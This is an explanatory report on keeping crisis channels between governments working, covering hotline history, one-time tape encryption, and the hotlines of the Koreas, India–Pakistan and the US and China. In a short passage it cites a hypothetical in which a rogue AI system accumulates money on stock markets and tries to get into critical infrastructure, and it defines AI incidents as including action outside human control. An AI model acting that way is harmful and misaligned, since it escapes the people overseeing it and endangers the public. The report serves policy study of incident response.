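# Keeping government and diplomatic communication open in a cyber or AI crisis

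## What a crisis channel does and how it can fail

A crisis channel is a technical and organisational arrangement that two or more governments keep ready to exchange messages in an emergency. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline is a crisis channel with a dedicated link between fixed endpoints, for text or voice. Governments set up most hotlines with nuclear weapons in mind, but they now also have to plan for emergencies that begin in computer networks or with an AI system that has gone wrong.

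If a government's power grid fails and engineers find intruders in the control systems, the intelligence service may suspect a rival state but be unable to prove it. An imminent threat to essential infrastructure ranks at level five, or "black", the top of the US government's six-step scale for cyber incidents, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. The head of government would want to speak to the country's own generals and then to the rival's leader, but a long blackout can take the phones down too. A 2018 advisory report that Matthews cites listed communications among the services that a major grid failure could disrupt.

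Phones may be unsafe even when they work. In response to Chinese state-linked spying on commercial phone networks, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2024), told senior officials to assume that all communications between mobile devices, including government phones, are "at risk of interception or manipulation".

There may also be no attacker. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) lists the failures that the United States went through over more than a week in November 2026: a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights, bank outages, and problems in the National Security Agency's internal systems. Officials said they had no evidence that the incidents were linked or that malicious actors were behind them. President Trump blamed the grounded flights on "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack". In a week like that, a government could mistake equipment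 failures for an attack and retaliate.

### Asking, warning, denying and agreeing to stop

The government in the blackout wants to ask the other government whether it was responsible and whether more is coming. *To the Point of Failure*, a study by Walker and Wehsener (2022) for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes a similar need on 11 September 2001. American forces had raised their nuclear alert level, and Vladimir Putin wanted reassurance from George W. Bush.

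Governments can use a crisis channel to warn each other about events that might look like an attack. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of planned missile launches and to communicate about nuclear weapons accidents, so that neither would mistake a test or a mishap for an attack. They can also use a channel to deny a suspicion the other side already holds. In 2020 American defence officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, then the top US officer, reportedly promised to call his Chinese counterpart before any attack. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) counts this among the few publicly known cases in which such contact seems to have calmed things down.

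A crisis channel can also help governments agree to stop fighting. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that a war stays limited only if both sides understand the same limits, which they may not manage by guessing. Ending a war also takes communication, especially when neither side meant to start it. Without a channel, two governments could both want to stop and have no way of telling each other.

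States have sent threats as well as reassurance through the hotline, which Miller calls a conduit. *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* (Wehsener and Mishra, 2023) summarises a 2023 workshop in London where several participants held that hotlines lose their use once a country has decided on war, since an attacker will not give up the advantage of moving first. A call during the blackout is therefore most useful if the rival did not cause it, or caused it but does not want to escalate further.

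### Who is at each end

A call's usefulness depends on who answers it. Leaders can decide almost anything, including to call off an attack, and can issue orders within minutes of an agreement. The United States and China announced a secure phone link between their presidents in April 1998, according to the defence site War on the Rocks. A leaders' line is fast, but according to Miller it bypasses the normal policy process and can temporarily shut most of the government and the military out of the exchange. Two leaders may agree on something before they have seen the relevant intelligence.

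Militaries can hold back an aircraft or explain a ship's movements, but they cannot settle the dispute that put the ship there. Some of the London participants thought that military lines often work better than political ones because lives depend on them immediately. Their example was the line that American and Russian forces used in Syria to keep out of each other's way. A military line can still be slow even when the equipment is in place. Crypto Museum lists 23 countries, including China, that the US Defense Telephone Link reaches, but a call to China requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

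**Diplomats** can state their government's position, find the right ministry for a question and draft terms. For anything new, they usually need instructions from home, which take hours or days to arrive. During the Cuban missile crisis, some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev arrived many hours late because they went through embassies. Agreed message formats and permanent staff shorten the delay. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, continuously staffed offices in Washington and Moscow, have exchanged arms control and other notifications since 1988. Staff at the American center, which is part of the State Department, can pass on a standard notification at any hour because the two governments have already agreed what it contains.

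**Technical response teams** repair networks or examine a misbehaving AI model. They can share a sample of malicious code, say which systems it has reached, and disconnect or patch whatever they control, but they cannot promise restraint on behalf of a state. Teams that already know each other could do this work in minutes or hours, but a team that needs political clearance for each message is no faster than an embassy.

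Elmgren and Koh, who study US–China relations at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, find this level missing between the two countries. They argue that the existing channels lack people who could describe an AI incident and judge how much it matters. They would let notifications go to technical staff without first going up the political chain. To make that acceptable, they would limit the channel to technical facts and exclude discussion of blame. That seems a sensible compromise, but a government in a blackout would have to ask someone else who was responsible, which is what it most wants to know.

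### What a message needs

Security engineers separate three properties that everyday talk of a "secure line" runs together.

- **Availability** means that the message gets through. A phone line loses it when the batteries at the exchange run out on the second day of a blackout.
- **Confidentiality** means that outsiders cannot read the message. A call loses it when an intruder inside the phone company can record the conversation.
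- **Authenticity** means that the message comes unaltered from the stated sender. A call lacks it when the foreign minister's voice on the line is a computer's imitation.

The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *authenticity* as "the property that data originated from its purported source".

A message can have availability, authenticity or confidentiality without the others. A televised address is available and, if the broadcaster is trustworthy, authentic, but it isn't confidential. An encrypted call to an impostor is confidential but not authentic, which makes it worse than no call.

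End-to-end encryption allows only the sender's and recipient's devices to decrypt a message, so the carrier cannot read it. If two ministers talk through an app with this protection on a phone network that spies have penetrated, the spies will learn that a call took place but not what the ministers said. CISA recommends end-to-end encryption to senior officials for that reason. It does not keep the channel available, and it protects nothing once an intruder controls one of the devices or accounts. Expert Insights' *CISA Warns of Rising Global Campaigns Targeting Secure Messaging Apps* describes how attackers link their own device to a victim's account and read the messages as they arrive.

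An out-of-band channel shares no network, account or supplier with the system that may be compromised. For example, a ministry with intruders in its email could run the repair over satellite phones that it bought from another company and never connected to its own network. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods and defences, advises organisations to plan for such a channel instead of relying on the chat program inside the network under attack. Open Security Architecture's *SC-37 Out-of-band Channels*, which reproduces a US government standard, explains that the separation prevents a compromise of the ordinary channel from affecting the other one. This is hard to achieve because even two phones from different companies can fail together if both companies depend on the same cable.

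### Five ways to fail

A caller can face five problems: the link is down, someone is listening in, the person at the other end may be an impostor, nobody answers, or the other side does not believe the message.

Losing a link is itself alarming. In 1961, the year of the Berlin crisis, an accidental fault cut the connection between NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers. The headquarters lost contact with three missile warning systems, and Walker and Wehsener write that its staff were left wondering whether an attack had begun. A channel between governments can also fail because of a break inside one of them. Putin's attempt to reach Bush in 2001 got as far as the White House, but staff there could not reach Bush aboard Air Force One.

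The mere suspicion of a tap may keep states from using a channel, because many of them, according to Walker and Wehsener, regard an intercepted message as a greater risk than one that fails to send. In the blackout, the rival will hear the call anyway, so the government needs to protect the conversation it has beforehand with its generals and allies, in which it works out what it will offer and what it fears.

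Hoax callers posing as foreign leaders have already got through to several real leaders. The London participants expected deepfakes (AI-made imitations of a face or voice) to make checking identities harder, and wanted technical ways to verify a message.

These three failures are losses of availability, confidentiality and authenticity, in that order. All three are technical, so engineers can add a second route, encrypt the traffic, or arrange for the two governments to exchange secret keys in person while relations are calm. They can also test these safeguards before a crisis.

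Nobody can test in advance whether the other side will choose to answer. Chinese officials left American calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001, though the line existed. A government may fail to answer because it has no rule about who is allowed to pick up, or because its officials fear political consequences at home for talking to an adversary. Some of the London participants suggested that a state that gains leverage from the danger may not want a channel that reduces it. The caller often cannot tell which reason applies, or whether the phone is broken.

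A message may also arrive intact and from the right person, but fail because the recipient thinks it is a lie. Miller notes that a government planning a surprise could use a hotline to deceive. Walker and Wehsener report that the analyst Tong Zhao attributes China's reluctance to use crisis channels to a fear of disinformation spread through them. According to a commentary in China-US Focus, when trust is low, people by default assume the worst about anything unclear. This distrust affects denials most, because a guilty government would use the same words as an innocent one.

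Refusal and disbelief are political failures that better equipment does not cure. Walker and Wehsener instead sort failures by cause (operational, accidental, adversarial and institutional), and they are fairly hopeful about the institutional ones. But the five quick repairs they propose are maintenance, rehearsal, modernisation, devices as convenient as an ordinary phone, and clear procedures for who may call. These do not include a repair for deliberate refusal or lack of trust, although both are in their list of failures. A technical fix does help where distrust comes from fear of impersonation, because it can prove who sent a denial, although it cannot prove that the denial is true.

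### Why a cyber or AI crisis is harder on the channel

A cyberattack can compromise a crisis channel before either side makes the first call. Governments built hotlines mostly for crises in which the threat was a missile or a fleet, separate from the telephone. Analysts doubted that the Washington–Moscow line would survive a nuclear war, but short of war, the two sides could expect it to work.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly separate routes at once. The blackout could go further and cause all five failures. Loss of power shuts down the phone network. Intruders already inside the phone companies' systems can listen to whatever still works, and could use recordings of officials' voices to impersonate them. An official abroad has good reason not to take a call from a country with compromised networks. If the call does go through, a denial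 is hard to check because the evidence is in damaged computers that investigators may need weeks to examine.

AI adds a difficulty that better lines would not remove. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm through malfunction, misuse or action outside human control. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous craft losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell China quickly that the craft's actions are unintended. In another scenario, an AI system from a third country's laboratory starts accumulating money on the stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing may have only minutes to act together.

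Officials who answer a crisis channel may not know what the AI system involved is doing. Elmgren and Koh note that the United States and China both have underdeveloped domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents, and that they share no definitions or procedures to fall back on. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Officials can use it to ask, warn or deny only if somebody at one end has the facts, and they can agree to stop the system only if somebody is still able to stop it.

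## The Washington–Moscow hotline since 1963

### Twelve hours for one letter

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev negotiated largely by letter. Each letter went through an embassy and crossed the Atlantic as an encoded telegram, which officials then decoded and translated. On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a letter of about 3,000 words proposing a settlement. Washington needed about 12 hours to receive, decode, translate and interpret it, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. That figure comes from later histories, which do not break it down by step.

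A second, tougher letter arrived from Moscow at 11 the next morning, when the White House had barely drafted a reply to the first. It demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy replied to the first letter and acted as if he had never received the second. Koop's *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012) describes how the two leaders had by then resorted to communicating through the news media. This was quick but public, so neither man could say anything he wanted to keep from his allies or his own generals.

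The idea of a direct line was already several years old when the Cuban missile crisis made it urgent. Thomas Schelling had proposed one in 1958, and in 1960 the magazine editor Jess Gorkin published an open letter to Eisenhower and Khrushchev asking for one. American diplomats and officers reportedly objected because they did not want the president talking to the Russians without their knowledge.

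### What the two governments agreed

American and Soviet negotiators signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963. Its main text, only a few sentences long, says the link is for use "in time of emergency", a term the two sides left undefined. The Americans had argued in a working paper the previous December that listing every situation in advance was neither necessary nor desirable. Each government promised to keep the link working on its own territory and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to reply.

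A longer annex sets out the practical details, including who paid the rent on the line. The Soviet Union paid for the section from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the section from Washington to London, and they split the cost between Helsinki and London. Each side also gave the other four sets of teleprinters and a year's worth of spare parts.

Kennedy (1963) called the hotline agreement "a limited but practical step forward in arms control". In its 1964 platform, the Republican Party complained that he had opened a hotline to a sworn enemy before opening one to a proven friend.

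### How a message travelled

Suppose the president wanted to write to the Soviet premier in 1965. An operator at the main American terminal, in the Pentagon, would type his message in English on a teleprinter, an electric typewriter that sends each keystroke down a telegraph line. A cipher machine would encrypt the signal. The first transatlantic telephone cable carried it to London, through an exchange in Second World War tunnels, and other cables took it through Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. There another cipher machine decrypted it, and an American teleprinter printed the English text for Soviet translators. East German teleprinters in the Pentagon printed the Soviet messages in Russian.

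The line carried 66 words a minute, according to Cryptolog (1983), a journal of the US National Security Agency. At that speed, Khrushchev's 3,000-word letter would have taken about 45 minutes to arrive. Translating it would have taken longer, but the translators could have started before it had all arrived.

A second telegraph circuit ran by radio from Washington to Moscow through Tangier, Morocco. Operators used it to discuss how to run the link, and the equipment at both ends had to be able to switch to it quickly if the cable failed.

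Washington sent a test message every even hour, and Moscow every odd hour. Staff chose poems, stories and other texts without political content. The Americans are said to have avoided *Winnie-the-Pooh* because the bear is a symbol of Russia. On the opening day, 30 August 1963, Washington sent the sentence about the quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* quotes a newspaper report of the time that called the Russian reply "completely unintelligible" to the American operators. Koop describes the reply as a poetic account of the sun setting over Moscow. The hourly tests kept the crews in practice and ensured that neither side could go much more than an hour or two without noticing a broken line.

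The hotline was designed for text, and the famous red telephone is a myth. The two governments preferred text partly because a leader on the phone has to respond immediately, and under pressure may say something careless or misunderstand an interpreter. A written message leaves time to think and gives both sides a record of the exact words. Each leader wrote in his own language so that the receiving side's translators could work from the original. Engineers in the 1960s could also hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government, and the better methods that followed in the 1970s were national secrets that neither side would show the other.

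### One-time tape

Text was much easier to protect. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits (ones and zeros). The key was a second stream of bits, generated at random and punched into paper tape with five positions across its width, a format that the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in Cryptologic History" Calendar* (2024) also describes. The cipher machine compared the letter with the key one position at a time. Where the two bits were the same it sent 0, and where they differed it sent 1. Mathematicians call this operation "exclusive or", or XOR. The receiving machine did the same thing with an identical tape, which restored the letter:

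| | Washington | Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in | 10100 (the letter) | 11001 (the cipher) |
| Key tape | 01101 | 01101 |
| Comes out | 11001 (the cipher) | 10100 (the letter) |

A spy who tapped the cable and recorded 11001 would learn nothing about the letter. All 32 possible five-bit keys are equally likely, and each would turn 11001 into a different character. With the key 00110, for example, it would decode to 11111. The same is true of a whole message. Every text of the right length has a key that would produce it, so a faster computer does not help the spy.

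This works only if the key is random, is as long as the message, and is never reused. Suppose an operator used 01101 again for a second letter, 00111. The machine would send 01010. If a spy applied XOR to the two intercepted groups, 11001 and 01010, the key would cancel out, leaving 10011, the same result as applying XOR to the two original letters. With a few pages of such text, a codebreaker could use the regularities of ordinary language to work out both messages. Operators therefore destroyed each tape after use.

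One-time tape protects confidentiality better than it protects authenticity. An attacker without the tape could not compose a sensible message from scratch, but if he controlled the cable, he could alter a real one. Changing the last bit of an enciphered letter, such as 11001, would change the last bit of the decoded letter, even if the attacker did not know what the letter was. If he correctly guessed a standard phrase, he could replace it with another of the same length.

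Neither government had to reveal anything about its own ciphers. The machines came from a Norwegian firm, Standard Telefon og Kabelfabrik, a subsidiary of the American company ITT, which sold them commercially for about $1,000 each. The design was already standard within NATO, according to Crypto Museum. The hardware performed an XOR operation using valves and relays. Crypto Museum explains that machines of this type are unclassified because all the secrecy lies in the tape.

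Each side made the key tapes for the messages it sent and gave the other side a copy, so neither had to encrypt its own messages with keys the other had made. According to Koop and Crypto Museum, American couriers took tapes to the US embassy in Moscow, which passed them to the Soviet terminal. Under the 1963 annex, tapes for the Soviet terminal were instead to travel through the Soviet embassy in Washington. The system needed a steady supply of tapes because the hourly tests used up key as well.

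In today's terms the hotline had end-to-end encryption. The telephone companies in London or Copenhagen could still lose the connection, however.

### Bulldozers, satellites and email

Cryptolog lists four accidents that cut the original line: a fire in a Baltimore manhole, a farmer in Finland who dug up the cable with his tractor, a bulldozer in Copenhagen and a deep-sea fishing trawler. The radio circuit took over each time, but the accidents worried both governments enough that in 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, which would not depend on other countries' cables.

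The United States provided one circuit through Intelsat, a commercial system whose satellites stay above a fixed point on the equator. Such satellites cannot be seen from the far north of the Soviet Union, so the Soviets used their Molniya satellites, which follow long, looping orbits that take them high over the northern hemisphere. Each was visible from both countries for about eight hours at a time. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, one antenna followed the satellite in use while another picked up the next, and the handover interrupted the link for 14 to 20 seconds.

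The new circuits opened in January 1978, after years of testing. In the *Annex to the Agreement on Measures to Improve the Direct Communications Link*, the two governments had agreed to keep each old circuit until both were ready to give it up. They dropped the radio and kept the cable, and every message now went out over three systems at once. Any interruption of more than five milliseconds counted as a failure. When lightning struck inside the fence at Fort Detrick in July 1982, staff had the station working again within seven minutes. In 1983, it was out of action for a total of 35 minutes.

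All three systems nevertheless met at the Pentagon, so a fire there could have disabled all three at once, and adding satellites would not have prevented this. That is presumably why there was another terminal inside Raven Rock Mountain, the Pentagon's backup site.

In 1980 the two governments replaced the Norwegian cipher machines with German ones that used the same one-time method. The *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines, which were much faster than teleprinters and could send maps, photographs and handwriting. The random key now came on floppy disks. In 1986 Gorbachev faxed Reagan a 13-page handwritten letter. The teleprinters stayed in service as a precaution until 1988.

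Since January 2008 the hotline has been a dedicated computer network running over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable. Leaders' messages go by email, and the operators coordinate by chat. CATALINK, a proposed successor, is intended to survive worse network damage than the current hotline can.

The presidents also talk over a separate Direct Voice Link, which dates from about 1990 and shares the hotline's satellites. In December 2021 it carried a video call between Biden and Putin. Staff usually schedule its calls in advance so that interpreters can attend. According to Koop, the two countries' agreements designate only the text line for top-level crisis communication.

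### June 1967

The hotline carried its first substantive message almost four years after it opened, according to the *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. Koop mentions reports of an earlier American message on the day of Kennedy's assassination in 1963. On the morning of 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. At 7:59 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that the fighting must stop and that the Americans should use their influence with Israel.

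The start was awkward. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had assumed that the line ended at the White House. He discovered that it ended at the Pentagon and ordered a connection. Kosygin wanted to know whether Johnson was at the machine. The American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address the premier, and Johnson's first message accordingly went out to "Comrade Kosygin". Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, was in the Situation Room that week. He later recalled, in a *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the Office of the Historian, that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them.

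Johnson sent a fuller reply the same morning, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, promising to use American influence to end the war. In a message on 6 June he asked Moscow to support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal, and complained that the Soviet press was accusing the United States of taking part in the aggression. Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer, and in the meantime his ambassador at the UN agreed to a ceasefire that did not mention withdrawal. The hotline was working, but Kosygin had lost touch with his delegation in New York. Johnson wrote back that evening to confirm the deal before Moscow could retreat from it. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have accepted the earlier wording, which suited the Soviets better.

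The hotline's clearest success came on 8 June, when Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and the US Navy sent aircraft to the scene. Soviet observers could have thought the planes were joining the war. Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin about the attack and why the aircraft were there. Thompson said that this was exactly what the line was for and that it made a big impression on the Russians.

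On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing in Syria, Kosygin wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act on its own, by military means if necessary, and that this could lead to a clash with the United States. Notations on the messages, which the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* reproduces, record how quickly the exchange moved:

| Message on 10 June (Washington time) | Sent | Received | Reached Johnson |
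|---|---|---|---|
| Kosygin's threat | 8:48 | 8:52 | 9:05 |
| Johnson's reply | 9:39 | not noted | |
| Kosygin | 9:44 | 9:52 | 10:05 |
| Johnson | 10:58 | not noted | |
| Kosygin | 11:31 | 11:34 | 11:43 |
| Johnson | 11:58 | 11:59 | |

The two sides exchanged six messages in just over three hours, a quarter of the time a single letter had taken in 1962. The threat reached Johnson 17 minutes after it left Moscow. His side spent most of its time thinking, as he took 25 minutes to approve the first reply and the operators sent it nine minutes later.

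Thompson checked that the Russian text contained the words "including military". He could do that only because Kosygin had written in Russian and the Americans had the original at hand.

Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* reports CIA director Richard Helms's recollection that people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, left early to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire. Johnson kept his written reply calm but ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow. Some advisers worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down, and moving the fleet may have made it easier to send a polite one.

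The hotline's contribution to the outcome is hard to judge. The fighting in Syria stopped because Israel accepted a ceasefire, and the White House learned of this from the televised Security Council session. But the line let Kosygin state his limit while there was still time to act on it, and his message prompted American pressure on Israel within the hour. The line also carried a threat of war faster than any earlier system could have, and it would have carried a counterthreat from Johnson just as fast.

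### Later messages, and crises without any

The public record of later use is much thinner. A State Department narrative published with the 1963 memorandum confirms that the line carried messages during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, but does not give their contents. Koop lists the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 among the conflicts in which leaders used the line. Crypto Museum lists it too, but its page draws on Koop's work, so it is not independent confirmation. The secrecy is deliberate. Under a 1985 presidential directive, only the president may release even the fact that someone has used the line.

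Some messages had little to do with preventing war. In April 1969, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, Nixon used the hotline to ask the Soviets to help look for survivors. Carter sent Brezhnev a more personal message, which the Soviets considered an improper use of the line. They had a point, since using a hotline for everyday correspondence makes its messages less alarming. The American working paper of 1962, however, had argued that other uses would not make the link less effective.

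The leaders did not use the line in two of the most dangerous episodes of the period. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers wrongly showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. A message might have frightened Moscow about an alarm that the Americans were about to dismiss. In November 1983, the NATO exercise Able Archer led the Soviets to think that the United States might be preparing for nuclear war. To use the line, they would have had to ask the enemy they suspected about its plans for a surprise attack.

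### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Most messages the two countries need to exchange about nuclear weapons are too routine for a head of government. For example, each country's radar crews should know in advance when the other plans to test a missile. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital to handle such messages, and the centers began operating on 1 April 1988.

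The two systems differ most in who may send a message. A hotline message needs the president's explicit approval, and two people must be present at the terminal to prevent an accidental release. Staff at a Center need no such approval for standard notices, such as those required by a 1988 agreement on missile launches. Under that agreement, a side planning to launch a strategic ballistic missile must give at least 24 hours' notice of the date, the launch area and the expected impact area. The duty officer has nothing to negotiate, and the other side's warning crews can check what their sensors detect against the notice.

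The Centers' link, like the hotline, first used teleprinters and one-time tape, then fax. It switched to secure email in late 1995, more than a decade before the hotline did, and added a chat channel for the operators. After the Soviet Union broke up, the network expanded to include Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The Centers' work grew from a couple of agreements to more than 16, and since 2013 they have also had a role in passing messages about cyber incidents.

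This traffic is useful beyond its content because a government that receives correct notices for years has some reason to believe the next one, and can tell from a missing notice that something has changed. The weakness is that governments send most of the notices because a treaty requires them.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had required each side to notify the other of changes in its forces. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement.

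The hotline rests on the 1963 memorandum and its later amendments, and the Centers rest on the 1987 agreement, so New START's expiry did not close either of them. However, the expiry removed the legal basis for a large category of messages. It is unclear how much traffic the Centers still carry.

The two governments were not making much progress on a replacement either. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked. When the six months ended in August, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

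On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint statement, which appears in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four short points concern the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

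The declaration does not mention hotlines, launch notifications or the Centers. It gives no date for the dialogue and does not name the officials who will conduct it. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps for managing nuclear risks. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, told the AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*).

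Washington broke off its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine, and China has not held a formal meeting with the United States on nuclear arms control since November 2023. The 1963 hotline and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow do not include Beijing. A dialogue among the three governments would still be an improvement, and it could sensibly start with communication, because they could agree to announce missile launches to one another without giving up any warheads.

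## Military and leaders' hotlines that went unanswered

North and South Korea, India and Pakistan, and the United States and China all have hotlines, but in each pair one side has at some point refused to talk during a crisis, usually while the equipment was working. The two Koreas connected their Red Cross offices in September 1971, and India and Pakistan connected their army headquarters after their war that December. The United States and China set up their line in 1998.

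### India and Pakistan

The main hotline between India and Pakistan connects two army officers, the directors general of military operations. Each knows where his country's troops are and can get orders to them quickly. Their staffs have talked every week since the early 1990s. They mostly discuss shooting across the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. Because the call is routine, neither side concedes anything by making it. In February 2021 the directors used the hotline to agree to observe a ceasefire along the boundary, and the ceasefire mostly held for four years.

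The hotline between India and Pakistan didn't help in March 2022, when India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had not called to warn it, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it had to work out for itself that the missile was not the start of an attack.

On 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck what it called terrorist camps in Pakistan. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, but that the Pakistani side had brusquely refused to talk and warned of a severe response. Over the next three days, each country attacked the other's air bases with missiles and drones.

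India's foreign ministry later said that Pakistan's embassy in Delhi had requested the call that led to the ceasefire at 12:37 on 10 May. The Pakistani side then had technical trouble connecting to the hotline, and Ghai was not free until 15:35, so the directors spoke about three hours after the request. They agreed that all firing would stop at 17:00, less than an hour and a half later. Drones and shelling continued that night, and Ghai sent a complaint over the hotline the next morning. On 12 May the directors spoke again, confirmed the ceasefire and agreed to consider reducing the number of troops at the front.

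How much the hotline contributed is disputed. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did and said that the United States had mediated it. Pakistan thanked him. India insists that the two directors agreed the ceasefire directly and that Pakistan asked for the call, while Pakistan's military denies having asked for a ceasefire. These accounts are easier to reconcile than the governments admit. American pressure may well have persuaded one or both sides to stop, but someone still had to set a time and pass it to the troops. The directors could do that without politicians from the two countries having to call each other.

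### The two Koreas

On the main line between the Koreas, officials at Panmunjom, the border village, call at nine in the morning and again at five in the afternoon. If the other side picks up, the line is open. Separate military lines near the east and west coasts help to manage border crossings and prevent naval clashes. North Korea has repeatedly cut some or all of these lines, sometimes with an announcement and sometimes by letting the phone ring:

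| Cut | Occasion | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| August 1976 | North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at Panmunjom | February 1980 |
| September 1980 | Talks on a prime ministers' meeting broke down | September 1984 |
| November 2008 | South Korea backed a UN resolution on human rights in the North | August 2009 |
| May 2010 | South Korea imposed sanctions over the sinking of its warship *Cheonan* | January 2011 |
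| March 2013 | New UN sanctions and US–South Korean exercises | June 2013; a military line in September |
| February 2016 | South Korea closed the joint industrial park at Kaesong | January 2018 |
| June 2020 | Activists in the South sent propaganda leaflets across the border | July 2021 |
| August 2021 | US–South Korean exercises | October 2021 |
| April 2023 | No reason given; it followed exercises and a quarrel over the Kaesong factories | Still cut in late 2025 |

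Most of the cuts were protests at something South Korea, the United States or the UN had done. A cut is an easy protest to make and to reverse, and North Korea has often restored the lines when it wanted talks, as it did before the 2018 Winter Olympics. But it also tends to cut them just as tension rises.

Technicians connected the offices of Moon Jae-in and Kim Jong Un by hotline in April 2018 and tested the line for a little over four minutes. The two leaders are not known to have ever spoken on it, though they met in person and exchanged letters.

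North Korea was still not answering the lines in November 2025, when South Korea wanted to discuss North Korean soldiers straying over the border and had to propose the talks at a press briefing. That July, South Korea had sent six North Koreans home by boat. It announced the plan through the American-led UN Command, which has its own phone to the North Korean army at Panmunjom. The North did not reply, but its vessels were waiting at the handover point. North Korea uses the UN Command's phone when it wants to pass on a message. In October 2024 it told the American side in advance that it would cut roads and fortify the border, so that nobody would misread the work. It evidently still sees value in warnings but no longer wants to exchange them with Seoul.

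### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began negotiating a phone link between their presidents after a military confrontation over Taiwan in 1996. They announced it in April 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days, according to Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026).

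In January 1998 the two governments had also signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up no phone line, only a series of meetings where naval and air officers review dangerous encounters and discuss how to avoid more. Since 2014 they have also had non-binding rules of behaviour to review. China has called off some meetings in protest, for example in August 2022, but the two sides later resumed them. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026) hosted one in Honolulu in May 2026. The latest took place in Shanghai on 18–20 November, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

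The military hotline, the Defense Telephone Link, dates from February 2008, after American officials had pressed for it for years. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, described its use in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. He said Chinese staff answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings, but when a call was about anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders and "nothing would happen".

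In 2015 the two militaries wrote down voluntary rules for arranging a call in a crisis, which appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015). A military that wants to talk sends a written proposal with the names and titles of both officials, the reason for the call, and a preferred and an alternative time. Ordinary calls need 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis either side may ask for one without notice. The other side should accept or decline in writing within 24 hours. If the requested official is unavailable, the other side may offer someone else, including someone of lower rank.

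These rules deal sensibly with an absent minister, but they give the other side a full day to reply and allow it to refuse. Johnson and Kosygin took far less time to reply in June 1967. The two governments also set up a hotline for cybercrime in 2016, but none of these arrangements obliges either side to talk.

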